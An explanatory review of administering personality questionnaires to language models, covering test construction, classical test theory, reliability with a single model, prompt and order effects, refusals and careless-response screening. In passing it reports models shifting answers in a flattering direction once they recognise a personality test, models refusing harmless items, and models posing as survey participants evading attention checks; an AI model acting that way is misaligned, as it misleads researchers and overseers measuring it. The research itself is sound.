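# Psychological tests on language models: reliability, role-play, and whether a model is one respondent or many

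## How questionnaires measure people and how they are given to language models

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological characteristics that can't be observed directly, such as personality, values or intelligence. Its most common instrument is the questionnaire, a list of short statements or questions (items) with fixed answer options that are converted into numbers. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people and checked them on people. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and treated the scores as descriptions of the models.

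The first item on a fifty-item questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of test items, is "Am the life of the party". Respondents rate how well it describes them from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). If a forty-year-old woman picks 4, that answer alone is weak evidence, because she may be thinking of last weekend, want to look good, or have quiet friends. But she has been to parties and remembers roughly how she behaved, and she is instructed to compare herself with other people she knows of her own sex and about her own age. We can therefore reasonably treat her 4 as a noisy report on her own behaviour.

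Suppose a chat model answers 4 to the same item. The model has been to no parties, and there is no group of its own sex and age to compare it with. The answer could still be informative, perhaps because models that give high numbers here also write more effusively. It could equally reflect how people in the training text tend to answer such items, or a habit of favouring the fourth option whatever the item is about. One answer is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. *Is ChatGPT a narcissist teenager?*, a De Montfort University news item from October 2023, presented a high extraversion score under the heading "ChatGPT is a party animal" without addressing this problem.

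### How a test is built

The woman's answer gets most of its meaning from work that test designers did before she saw the item. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, lay out the steps for a personality test. Designers first propose a trait, a lasting disposition that they can only infer from many answers. The most widely used set of traits is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience ("intellect/imagination" in the IPIP questionnaire) and neuroticism (scored in reverse in the IPIP, as emotional stability). The designers then write items that people high in the trait should answer differently from people low in it. They write for a particular population, in this example English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and a sample of that population answers the items.

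Next comes a check on how the answers vary together. If the extraversion items work, people who give high ratings to "Start conversations" should tend to give high ratings to "Feel comfortable around people" and low ones to "Keep in the background". None of this need go along with "Like order", which belongs to conscientiousness. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding a small number of underlying dimensions that would produce such a pattern. For one trait, the model behind it is

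Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's answer to item i, ξ is that person's level of the trait, αᵢ is the item's baseline, and εᵢ is everything else that affected the answer, such as mood or misreading. The item's loading, λᵢ, is how far the answer shifts when the trait shifts by one unit. Designers drop or rewrite items with weak loadings, collect new answers, and repeat the process. They hold some responses back to make sure they have not fitted the test to chance features of one sample. They score individuals only after these steps.

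The loadings come entirely from differences between people, so a loading describes how a particular population answers a sentence. Before using the test on another group, designers have to check that the equation still holds there, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance.

Five of the ten extraversion items are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more extraversion. The other five, such as "Don't talk a lot", are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less. On a five-point scale, the scorer subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6 and then averages all ten. If the woman gives "Don't talk a lot" a 2, it counts as a 4, which is consistent with her answer about parties. Someone who ticks 4 on every line without reading ends up with five 4s and five 2s, an average of 3, which looks like an ordinary score. The IPIP questionnaire alternates the two kinds of item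 and scatters each trait's items through the list, because respondents who can see what a block of items has in common may start giving them all the same answer.

A score of 3.8 means little without something to compare it with. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, took their human comparison from a public file of about a million completed IPIP questionnaires. They kept the 603,322 respondents who had a complete set of valid answers and whose internet address had only one submission. They then expressed language models' scores as distances from the human average, in human standard deviations. They treated these results only as descriptions, without assuming that the questionnaire measures the same thing in models and people.

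Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between respondents that reflects real differences rather than error. One common sign of it is repeatability, the agreement between a respondent's answers on two occasions. For the Mini-IPIP6, a very short questionnaire, IPIP lists correlations between scores a year apart of .66 for openness and .71 for honesty-humility. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same standing relative to everyone else. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended trait. Sühr and colleagues illustrate the difference between reliability and validity with a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, perhaps the same one every time, even though the robot has no pulse to measure.

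### What a language model does with an item

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, write this probability as P(xₜ | x₍<t₎), where xₜ is the next token and x₍<t₎ is everything before it. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

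Suppose the text so far contains the party item, the rating scale and a request for a single digit, and the model assigns 2% to "1", 5% to "2", 18% to "3", 60% to "4" and 15% to "5". (In practice some probability also goes to other tokens, such as the first word of a refusal.) Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most likely token, so the answer is 4 every time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it gives an answer other than 4 about 40% of the time. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of a 4 from 60% to about 86%. A researcher can therefore make a model look more consistent by lowering the temperature, which has no counterpart in testing people.

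The model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. A fresh context is a new conversation without any earlier questions or answers, so the previous item cannot affect the model's response. The context often starts with a system prompt, instructions that a developer or researcher puts before the user's first message.

Language models are trained in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of books, articles and web pages. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then uses human examples and feedback to train the base model to follow instructions and present itself as a helpful assistant, the character that most users know as the model.

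Pre-training and post-training both matter when a model is given a questionnaire. The pre-training text very probably includes the questionnaire itself, because the IPIP items are on the open web, and the page with the fifty-item version shows the scoring key beside each item. Post-training affects what the model will claim about itself. In *I got ChatGPT to do a personality test*, Makowski (2023) asked ChatGPT how accurately each statement described it, and the chatbot often refused to answer.

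### Administering the test

Models still sometimes refuse to answer. In April 2026, Shao and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, seven questionnaires with a total of 157 items, five times in Chinese and five times in English. They sent each item as a separate request in a fresh context. The system message contained the test protocol, including guidance on how an AI should relate a statement about people to itself, and the user message contained the item and its answer options. They left the temperature at each provider's default. If a reply was empty, a refusal or otherwise unusable, they repeated the request, up to five attempts in all, and kept the first valid answer.

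Even after repeated attempts, 24.89% of the IPIP extraversion items had no valid answer, compared with 13.32% of items across all seven questionnaires. Models differed widely, with DeepSeek-V3.2 leaving 37.81% of all items without a valid answer and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite only 1.94%. These figures understate how often the models refused, since a refusal followed by a digit on the fourth attempt counts as an answer. Because the researchers averaged only the valid answers, a typical extraversion score is based on seven or eight items, compared with ten for a person.

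Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, also put each item in a fresh context, with a system message instructing the model to act as a respondent and output one of the permitted answers and nothing else. They used greedy decoding. For the 46 models in their panel with downloadable weights, they added constrained generation, in which software blocks every token outside the permitted list. This guarantees a complete set of answers but makes refusal impossible, so a model that would have declined the party item still gets a party score. As a cross-check, they read the model's next-token scores for the answer options instead of generated text, which shows how close the second-highest-scoring answer was to the highest. These scores are mostly available only for models whose weights are public.

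Researchers used to paste the whole questionnaire into one conversation, much as a person takes it in one sitting. By item thirty, the model is predicting its numerical answer from both the item and its twenty-nine earlier answers, and language models are very good at continuing patterns. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* blames this for skewed results in earlier studies. Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* also reports that models shifted their answers further in a flattering direction when researchers asked five or more questions than when they asked only a few, possibly because a handful of items is enough to identify the conversation as a personality test.

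Asking each question in a fresh context removes both problems but introduces another. Fifty answers come from fifty conversations that share only the model and the system prompt, and the researcher combines them into one profile.

Meyer and colleagues kept the wording of the human items, though they conceded that many presuppose a body or a will. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends removing anything that presupposes human experience and paraphrasing the rest so that a model cannot rely on memorised text. For example, one extraversion item in *LMLPA* (2024) is "To what extent do you produce lengthy responses?" This question suits a chatbot better because anyone can check the answer by counting words. But the resulting scores can't be compared directly with the human ones, because those 603,322 people rated themselves on parties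 and conversations, not on the length of their responses.

### Origins and purposes

Ye and colleagues trace the idea of testing machines as if they were people to 1964, when Thomas Evans wrote a program that could solve parts of intelligence tests. By 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski were using the name "psychometric AI" for the effort to build a system that excels at every established test of mental ability. Those tests mostly had right answers, so a program that scored well had at least solved some problems. Personality items such as "Am the life of the party" have no right answer, and they became practical to ask only once models could hold a conversation about anything.

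Two programmes then gave the newer work its names, "machine psychology" and "AI psychometrics". Thilo Hagendorff introduced the first term in 2023, and in *Machine Psychology* (2024) Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues argued for running behavioural experiments on models to learn how they arrive at their outputs. In their view, a self-report score applies only to a particular system prompt on a particular model, and researchers should not read it as a general property of the model. The second term is the title of a 2024 article by Max Pellert and colleagues, which dealt directly with questionnaires. By December 2025, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) had announced a "scientifically validated" personality test framework, which researchers from Cambridge and Google DeepMind had applied to 18 models.

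Meyer and colleagues give three reasons for testing language models this way. Developers deliberately cultivate a model's character and users form expectations about it, so both can use a description of it. Safety researchers want to know whether a model tends to make risky or harmful choices. And a growing number of social scientists use models as stand-ins for human participants, which is far cheaper than recruiting people. A safety assessment needs scores that predict what the model will do, whereas a stand-in for survey participants needs to reproduce the spread of human answers, and a model could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

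In May 2024, a Polish study, *Do Chatbots Exhibit Personality Traits?* (2025), gave the fifty IPIP items to four versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, ten times in each of two languages. It invited each chatbot to answer according to "who or what you are", then asked whether the answers characterised it. ChatGPT-4o at times replied: "No, these answers do not characterize me as a large language model." It had given the answers a typical human might give. When asked to answer again as itself, it came out less extraverted and less agreeable, and more conscientious and emotionally stable. The second profile is not clearly the more accurate one, because the researchers kept asking until the chatbot confirmed that it was answering as a chatbot, and repeated asking can itself produce that confirmation. Getting two profiles from one model raises the questions of what would make either set of answers trustworthy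 and whose answers they are. Even if a model gave the same fifty answers every time, that would not settle whose they were.

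## What reliability means when there is only one respondent

In psychology, a test's reliability depends both on how repeatable the answers are and on how much respondents differ from one another. If a chat model gives the same fifty answers every time, its answers are repeatable, but that doesn't establish that the test is reliable, because a single model gives no information about differences between respondents.

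### Observed score, true score and error

The definition comes from classical test theory, which Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick put into its standard form in 1968. The theory splits every score into two parts:

X = T + E

X is the score a respondent actually gets, T is the respondent's true score, and E is the error on this occasion. "True score" is a technical term for the average that the respondent would get over many repetitions of the test. T stays fixed for each respondent, while E changes from one occasion to the next and averages zero. Across a group of respondents the two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the observed scores. Reliability is the share that comes from T:

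reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

A hypothetical extraversion test, scored from 1 to 5, has an error variance of 0.21, so a respondent's score typically lands about 0.46 points from the true score. A psychologist gives the test to a group of adults whose true scores have a variance of 0.49, and the reliability is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.21), or 0.70. She also gives it to a panel of chat models that different companies have trained to be friendly in much the same way, and whose true scores have a variance of only 0.04. With the same error variance, the reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.21), or 0.16. Each model's scores are as repeatable as each person's, but the test is nearly useless for ranking the models because their true scores hardly differ.

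She could raise the figure without changing the test. Suppose she instructs half the models to answer as introverts and half as extraverts, and this moves the two halves' true scores two points apart. The variance of the true scores rises to 1.04 and the reliability to 0.83. So the scale's reliability for language models is defined only for a particular set of models and prompts. The same is true of Cronbach's alpha, the usual summary of internal consistency, which can also mislead when a model favours one answer option.

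With a single model, var(T) is zero because there is only one true score. If the model samples its answers and the error variance is 0.21, the reliability is 0/0.21, which is zero, as it would be for any other nonzero error variance. At temperature zero, the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, so the error variance is also zero and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, note that such deterministic settings guarantee perfect agreement on a retest but cover only a small fragment of what the model can do.

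Psychologists can't observe T, so they often estimate reliability by testing a group twice. If nobody's true score has changed and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, a person's two scores share only T. The covariance between the two sets of scores is then var(T), and dividing it by the variance of the observed scores gives a correlation equal to the reliability. The year-apart correlations for the Mini-IPIP6 are of this kind, although real changes in people over the year also lower them. Testing one model twice produces only one pair of scores, and a correlation requires many pairs.

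### Mr Brown and the fresh context

The theory defines T as an average over repetitions, but nobody can repeat a test on a person in the required way. Lord and Novick therefore borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, and asks again. Mr Brown is unsure, so he sometimes answers yes and sometimes no. After many rounds, the proportion of favourable answers is his true score.

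*Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) explains why the theory needs the brainwashing. The theory treats probability as a frequency in a long run of independent trials, such as throws of dice. Real people learn, get tired and become familiar with the questions, so their second answer depends on their first. Erasing Mr Brown's memory makes his answers independent, like dice throws, so the mathematics can apply to him. The paper calls the thought experiment "functional" because it serves to make the theory usable and neither supports nor refutes it.

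A language model starts each new conversation with no memory of its earlier answers, which is what the brainwashing was supposed to achieve in Lord and Novick's thought experiment. A researcher can therefore use a short script to send the same item in many new conversations, and the answers are independent draws from one distribution, provided that the company has not changed the model in the meantime.

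If the next-token probabilities are available, the researcher doesn't even need the repetitions. For the model that was 60% likely to answer the party item with a 4, the true score on that item is the average of the five possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

0.02 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.18 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.81

The error variance is about 0.67. If ten items each had this error variance and were given in separate contexts, their average would have a tenth of it, about 0.07. Psychologists cannot calculate these quantities for a person.

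The true score also changes with the temperature, which is a weakness in the concept. For the same model and item, it is 3.96 at a temperature of 0.5 and exactly 4 at temperature zero. None of these values is the correct one, because the classical definition requires only that a true score be the average that a particular procedure produces with this model. Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, makes a general objection of this kind to classical test theory. He calls the true score an "operationalist" concept, meaning that the measuring procedure defines it, and argues that the theory therefore has no adequate place for the attribute the test is supposed to measure. If someone answered every item on a six-point extraversion questionnaire by rolling a die, the true score on each would be 3.5, and the rolls would satisfy the theory's assumptions better than any human's answers, even though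 a die has no extraversion.

Repeating a test in fresh contexts therefore measures repeatability very well. If two models' averages differ by 0.2 points, enough repetitions will establish whether the gap is more than sampling noise under that prompt. But repetitions can't establish whether the test separates the models in some larger population, since that depends on var(T), the variance of true scores across that population. They are also no evidence of validity, because a test can give consistent scores without measuring what it is meant to measure.

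### What counts as a repetition

Even if the respondent's memory is erased, the researcher still has to decide which features of the test stay the same across repetitions. Any feature that stays fixed has the same effect each time, so its effect becomes part of T. If every repetition lists "strongly agree" last, and the model tends to choose whatever comes last, that tendency will look like a stable property of the model. The researcher can detect it only by changing the order of the options, which turns its effect into error.

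The simplest way to check reliability is to give the model the same test again under the same conditions. Any differences within one day come from sampling, but over months they can also come from updates to the model. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the 44-item Big Five Inventory every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024. They found no statistically significant change in the average scores, even though OpenAI replaced the model with a new version during that time. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports "fairly large" variation between test dates for GPT-3.5 earlier that year. On 9 June, the model's self-esteem score was far higher than on the other dates, and its Big Five answers were also at their most positive. A handful of sessions is too few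 to distinguish a change in the model from sampling variation, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The order of the items matters whenever earlier answers remain in the context. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested this on more than two dozen models with the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items on manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. They asked the items one at a time in a continuing conversation and repeated the test in 250 random orders. In the main experiments they set the temperature to zero to minimize random variation from sampling. Larger models varied less, but even in those with more than 400 billion parameters (the network's learned numbers), the answer to a single question typically strayed from its own average by more than 0.3 points on the five-point scale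 (one standard deviation) when the order changed.

The larger models' stability may also be partly an artefact. Tosato and colleagues point out that these models gave more extreme scores, such as very high agreeableness, and an answer already close to 5 has little room to move.

If each item is presented in a fresh context, item order can't cause variation. Tosato and colleagues confirm that shuffling had an effect only when the conversation history was kept. A researcher who wants a clean estimate of how a model responds to one item should use fresh contexts. But people use chatbots in long conversations, and for a researcher who wants to know how a model behaves there, fresh contexts would remove part of what they set out to measure.

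The effect of history also depends on the size of the model and on whether questions are sent one at a time or in batches. In an earlier workshop paper, *Personality at Scale*, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues (2024) found that keeping the history increased variation when they sent questions in batches of about ten. When they sent questions one at a time, history made large models steadier and small ones very erratic. The 2026 experiments, which used reworded questions for this comparison, showed the same split by size, with history reducing variation in the four models above 50 billion parameters and increasing it in the nineteen smaller ones.

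If a model gives the same answer after an item is reworded, memorised text becomes a less likely explanation for its consistency. Tosato and colleagues had a language model write 100 versions of each question, and two of the researchers checked them. In the models above 50 billion parameters, answers varied more across these versions than across reorderings alone. The smaller models showed no significant difference.

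Not all of this variation is necessarily error. Two sentences rarely mean exactly the same thing, so a respondent who rates them slightly differently may be reading carefully. For this reason, Löhn and colleagues insist that any rewritten item needs new evidence that it still measures what the original did. Reversing a statement's meaning is a cleaner test, because an attentive respondent should switch between agreeing and disagreeing. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 693 statements from 39 questionnaires and asked models whether they agreed with each statement and with its opposite. Some opposites added a "not", and others reversed the meaning without a negative word. Of the 15 models that could answer the prompts well enough to compare, ten reversed their answers about as often as chance would predict, or less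 often.

Differences caused by the answer format come closest to pure error, because the question stays the same. Shu and colleagues varied details as small as the space after the final colon. BLOOMZ-7B1, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, always gave a valid answer, but it kept its original answer for only 48% of the statements when a single space replaced a line break. Choosing at random between the two options would give about the same result. GPT-4 kept 93% of its answers under the same change.

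Most models did better when the researchers swapped "Yes" and "No" in the instructions or replaced them with "True" and "False". Shu and colleagues warn against reading too much into that result, because a model that agrees with everything passes both checks perfectly.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo under 2,500 combinations of settings, and 77 of the resulting profiles fell well outside the main cluster. Nearly all of these came from prompts in Arabic or Chinese with numbered options that ran from "1" for strong agreement to "5" for strong disagreement. The researchers suspect that the model had trouble connecting the numbers with their descriptions. If so, a model inclined to agree would answer "5", the usual number for strong agreement, and the scorer would record strong disagreement. A retest with the same prompt would repeat the mistake, so it would be easy to miss.

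### Why researchers reached opposite verdicts

Huang and colleagues judged the reliability of the Big Five Inventory on GPT-3.5-Turbo to be satisfactory. Shu and colleagues concluded that questionnaire prompts were insufficient for measuring models reliably, and Tosato and colleagues suggested that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. The three studies tested partly different models. Shu and colleagues tested 17, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but could not run open models above 13 billion parameters. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored at least 0.6 on all four of their consistency checks. So although Shu and colleagues were more pessimistic than Huang and colleagues, they also found GPT-3.5 to be among the most consistent models they tested. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and even the newest that Tosato and colleagues included,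 Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old.

The studies also measured different things and compared them with different standards. Huang and colleagues tested each model in 2,500 settings, combining five sets of instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label and two directions of the scale. They set the temperature to zero, shuffled the items and sent 17 to 27 of them at a time. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the standard deviations of the five trait scores across all settings were between 0.3 and 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 across people in a large human sample. They took this smaller spread and the lack of change over time as evidence of reliability.

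This comparison shows that changing the prompt moved GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores only about half as far as replacing one person with another would move a human score. It doesn't show that the questionnaire can distinguish between language models, which would require the variation across settings to be small compared with the differences between models. A standard deviation of 0.3 is an error variance of 0.09. If models' true scores have a variance of 0.04, as in the invented panel above, the reliability is 0.04/0.13, or about 0.31, which is poor by any usual standard. Huang and colleagues also describe their result as satisfactory internal consistency, but that term normally refers to how items vary together across respondents, not to a narrow spread in one model's trait scores.

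Tosato and colleagues found a similar number, a standard deviation above 0.3 in the largest models, and drew the opposite conclusion. But their figure is for single questions, while Huang and colleagues report trait scores that average eight to ten questions. Averaging cancels some of the error. If nine answers each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and their errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average is 0.3/√9, or 0.1. If all nine errors move together, it stays at 0.3. The errors in one running conversation are probably somewhere between these extremes, since each answer can influence the next. So Huang and colleagues may well have found more movement in trait scores than Tosato and colleagues did in their largest models, despite reaching the more optimistic conclusion. This is less surprising given that Huang and colleagues also changed the language and the answer labels.

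The remaining difference comes from the standard of comparison. Tosato and colleagues had in mind therapy, education, and legal and medical advice, where a developer cares about the occasional answer far from the average. For that concern, it does not matter how much people differ from one another or whether errors cancel across items, because a user receives one answer at a time. A researcher who wants an average profile of GPT-3.5-Turbo can tolerate the same variation by testing the model under many settings and averaging the results. Both are right about the numbers, but neither set of numbers is a reliability coefficient in the classical sense, because neither compares the error with true differences between models.

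Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. In the 2026 experiments, Tosato and colleagues compared models with reasoning switched on and off, and at different levels of reasoning effort. Answers generally varied more with reasoning, even though most of the models they could check assigned higher probabilities to the answers they gave. This should worry both kinds of user, since developers now use reasoning models widely. The researchers attribute the extra variation to a model writing a different justification each time and then answering in line with it. These runs used a temperature of 0.6 and also shuffled the questions, so the figures combine the effects of sampling and reordering. An experiment would have to vary both to estimate the contribution of each.

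### The evidence missing by 2024

Löhn and colleagues searched for papers that gave psychological tests to language models and selected 25 that appeared between June 2022 and September 2023. They graded each paper against seven requirements drawn from professional standards for human testing. The papers covered personality and values as well as abilities such as reasoning and creativity. On reliability, six papers did not address it, seven discussed it without investigating it, and twelve carried out at least one relevant check.

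Löhn and colleagues acknowledge that their grading was lenient. A paper passed if it ran a single reliability check of any kind, even if the result was poor. One of the twelve papers that passed asked models the same questions with the answer scale in ascending and then descending order, and concluded that the answers were unreliable. Two papers on creativity reported agreement between the judges who scored the model's output, which concerns the scoring more than the model. Others changed the wording of items or the order of answer options, and two computed measures of internal consistency such as Cronbach's alpha. Since any one of these checks was enough, the twelve papers are not comparable, and a model that looked stable in one might have failed the check used in another.

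The audit also found that 15 of the 25 papers tested only one model. Those researchers could measure repeatability, but to calculate reliability between respondents, they would have had to count something smaller than a model as a respondent, such as a persona or a single conversation.

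## Screening out careless people and judging a model's answers

Survey researchers who have tested a thousand people can exclude some from the analysis, and often do so for careless responding, which means answering without attending to what the items say. Bored or hurried respondents may tick the same box all the way down a page or pick boxes at random, and neither pattern reveals much about the trait being measured. A researcher testing a single language model can run some of the same checks for carelessness, but has no other respondents to analyze if the model fails them.

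### How researchers detect careless respondents

The simplest way to screen out careless people is to add questions with an obvious right answer. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, give the example "I have never brushed my teeth", since anyone who agrees with it is probably not reading. Other attention checks tell people which option to choose. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalyse a political survey in which a question about favourite colours instructed people to select red and green, whatever they preferred.

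Researchers can also time each page. Bowling and colleagues describe a cut-off of two seconds per item, so finishing a 20-item page in under 40 seconds suggests carelessness. Long runs of the same answer are also suspicious, at least when the items cover several traits or include both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed ones. Because a single different answer breaks a run, some researchers instead calculate the standard deviation of each person's answers, which is only 0.22 for nineteen 1s and one 2.

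Contradictory answers are another warning sign. Someone who strongly agrees with both "Start conversations" and "Don't talk a lot" has probably misread at least one of them. According to Curran (2016), in *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data*, all checks of this type assume that an attentive person answers consistently. Researchers choose the pairs by meaning or by finding items whose answers correlate strongly in the sample.

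These methods flag different people, so Curran recommends using several in sequence. *Variability and stability of autistic traits in the general population* applied four checks to 3,428 people and excluded anyone who was more than two standard deviations from the average in the suspicious direction on any of them. The check for long runs flagged 55 people, low variation 128, disagreement between similar items 83, and inconsistency between the odd and even items of a scale 414. Because some people failed more than one check, the total excluded was 602, or about 18%.

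Curran puts the average share of careless respondents at around 10%, and Bowling and colleagues give a range of 5% to 15%. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) found that 126 of 1,112 Turkish students (11.3%) taking a paper survey did not follow an instruction to tick "Neutral". Removing these students raised internal consistency, mostly on the two subscales with reverse-keyed items. But rates depend heavily on the sample and the method, and the published estimates that Ertuna and colleagues cite range from 3% to 46%. *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality* found that 14.4% of respondents from Amazon's Mechanical Turk claimed to have a made-up illness, compared with 0.5% of those from an online panel run by the polling company Ipsos.

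Researchers who study language models screen their human participants in the same way. *Value Portrait* (2025), which tests models' values, excluded people who failed more than two attention checks, finished a 20-minute survey in under six minutes, gave the same answer to every item of a questionnaire, or answered related questions inconsistently.

Most of these checks don't transfer well to language models. "I have never brushed my teeth" is true of a language model, so a correct answer from the model would get a person flagged. In *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025), one of the bogus items for human participants was "I can speak every language in the world fluently", which is much less absurd as a claim about a chatbot. Items that tell the respondent which answer to choose are too easy, because post-training teaches models to follow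 instructions. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) warns that attention checks and consistency tests may fail to detect language models posing as survey participants. Response times mostly reflect the length of the reply and the speed of the provider's computers. If each item is asked in a fresh context, the model doesn't see its earlier answers, and a run of identical answers appears only when the researcher puts them together. Contradictory pairs transfer best, since they only require the model to answer two statements with opposite meanings.

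### Dropping people and deleting answers

Suppose 1,000 people answer an extraversion item. Of these, 920 read it and give an average answer of 4, while 80 tick 3 without reading. The overall mean is

(920 × 4 + 80 × 3) / 1,000 = 3.92

If the checks identify the 80 careless people, the researcher can drop them and recover the mean of 4 among those who read the question. Bowling and colleagues report that careless respondents as a group tend to score closer to the midpoint than attentive ones, so the example is realistic in that respect.

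Suppose one model answers 100 pairs of opposite statements and contradicts itself on 8 of them. If the researcher deletes those 8 pairs, the remaining 92 will be perfectly consistent. But if the model had contradicted itself on 40 pairs, the remaining 60 would be perfectly consistent too. Deleting the contradictory pairs makes a model look consistent however often it contradicts itself.

In the survey, the 80 careless answers came from different people than the other 920, so the researcher could filter them out without losing information about the rest. All 100 pairs in the second example came from the same model, so its contradictions are evidence about it, just as its consistent answers are. The researcher should therefore report that the model contradicted itself on 8% of the pairs instead of filtering those pairs out.

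Asking the 8 pairs again in fresh contexts would make the finding more useful. If the contradictions appear only some of the time, they are probably sampling noise, which averaging many answers will reduce. If they recur every time, averaging won't help, and the model may be misreading negations or agreeing with whatever it is shown.

### The assumptions behind exclusion

Exclusion works best when bad respondents are a minority, and some detection methods depend on this. A cut-off of two standard deviations from the average treats the typical respondent as the standard. *Learning to Pay Attention* (Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis, 2026) uses statistical models to learn how answers vary together across a sample, then flags people whose answers don't fit the pattern. A single language model provides no such pattern, though a panel of them might. But most of the panel could look careless. In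 Shu and colleagues' test with reversed statements, most models did no better than chance. A researcher who took the typical model in that panel as the standard could flag the consistent models as unusual.

Excluding careless respondents is also easier to justify if carelessness is temporary and unrelated to the trait being measured. This is only partly true of people. Ertuna and colleagues cite evidence that carelessness varies within one person over time and even within one survey, but also that people low in conscientiousness, agreeableness or emotional stability are more prone to it. A researcher who screens a Big Five questionnaire for carelessness may therefore remove some people because of the traits the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

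A model doesn't get bored, and if each item is given in a fresh context, the model is in the same condition for the fiftieth item as for the first. Some failures are temporary, such as a lost connection or a reply that breaks off halfway. Contradictions usually aren't, because the same trained network produces both consistent and inconsistent answers. If a model agrees with a statement and its opposite because it tends to agree with everything, that tendency also affects its answers to items that have no opposite in the test. Deleting the contradictory pair would hide the problem without correcting those other answers.

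The people who remain after exclusion should still represent the population of interest. In the survey that Nakamura and Imai reanalyse, between 69% and 81% of respondents passed each of four attention checks, and the checks correlated with each other at only 0.41 to 0.47. Inattentive people sometimes pass by luck and attentive people sometimes fail by mistake, so those who pass may not resemble those who were paying attention, and the resulting bias can run in either direction. Exclusion can also change a sample's makeup. In *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality*, removing everyone who claimed to have the made-up illness reduced the number of Hispanic respondents.

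Nakamura and Imai propose a way to estimate the proportion of attentive respondents without sorting individuals into attentive and inattentive. The checks can be imperfect, but there must be at least three, and their errors must be unrelated among people with the same attentiveness and background characteristics. The estimate comes from how often the checks agree across many people, so it can't be made for a single model.

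When a researcher deletes a model's unusable answers, the remaining items may no longer represent the test. The ten IPIP extraversion items cover parties, conversation and being the centre of attention, among other things. If the deleted answers are mostly about parties, the remaining items measure something narrower, even though the score is still called extraversion.

Finally, researchers should set the rule before they see the results. Otherwise they can choose, perhaps without noticing, the cut-off that gives the most convenient answer. Keeping to a rule set in advance can be awkward even with people. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, planned to exclude anyone who answered two or more of five pairs of self-esteem items inconsistently. The rule would have removed 139 of their 515 human participants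 (27%), 95 of them only because of one particular pair, yet nobody had failed more than one of the four attention checks. The researchers suspected that this pair was badly worded, kept everyone, and reported that the planned rule and four variants led to the same conclusions.

The researchers could suspect the wording because so many people had contradicted themselves on the same pair of items. If a single model contradicts itself on one pair, a researcher has to test other models or rewrite the items to tell whether the model or the wording is responsible.

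Setting a rule in advance is the easiest of these requirements to meet with a model, but the rule has to cover more decisions than it would for people. A researcher could easily change the instructions or repeat the request until the answers look sensible, so the rule needs to specify the prompt, the number of attempts, what counts as a usable reply and the cut-off.

### Admitting models by comparison with people

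Ai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, tried to screen language models the way researchers screen out careless people, treating each model as a respondent. They gave personality questionnaires to 12 models, most of them small open models that are now several generations old. Seven produced usable answers. They rejected refusals, numbers outside the scale, and sets of answers that all fell on one side of the scale's midpoint. The questionnaires included both positive and negative descriptions of each trait, so an attentive respondent would be unlikely to agree with everything or disagree with everything.

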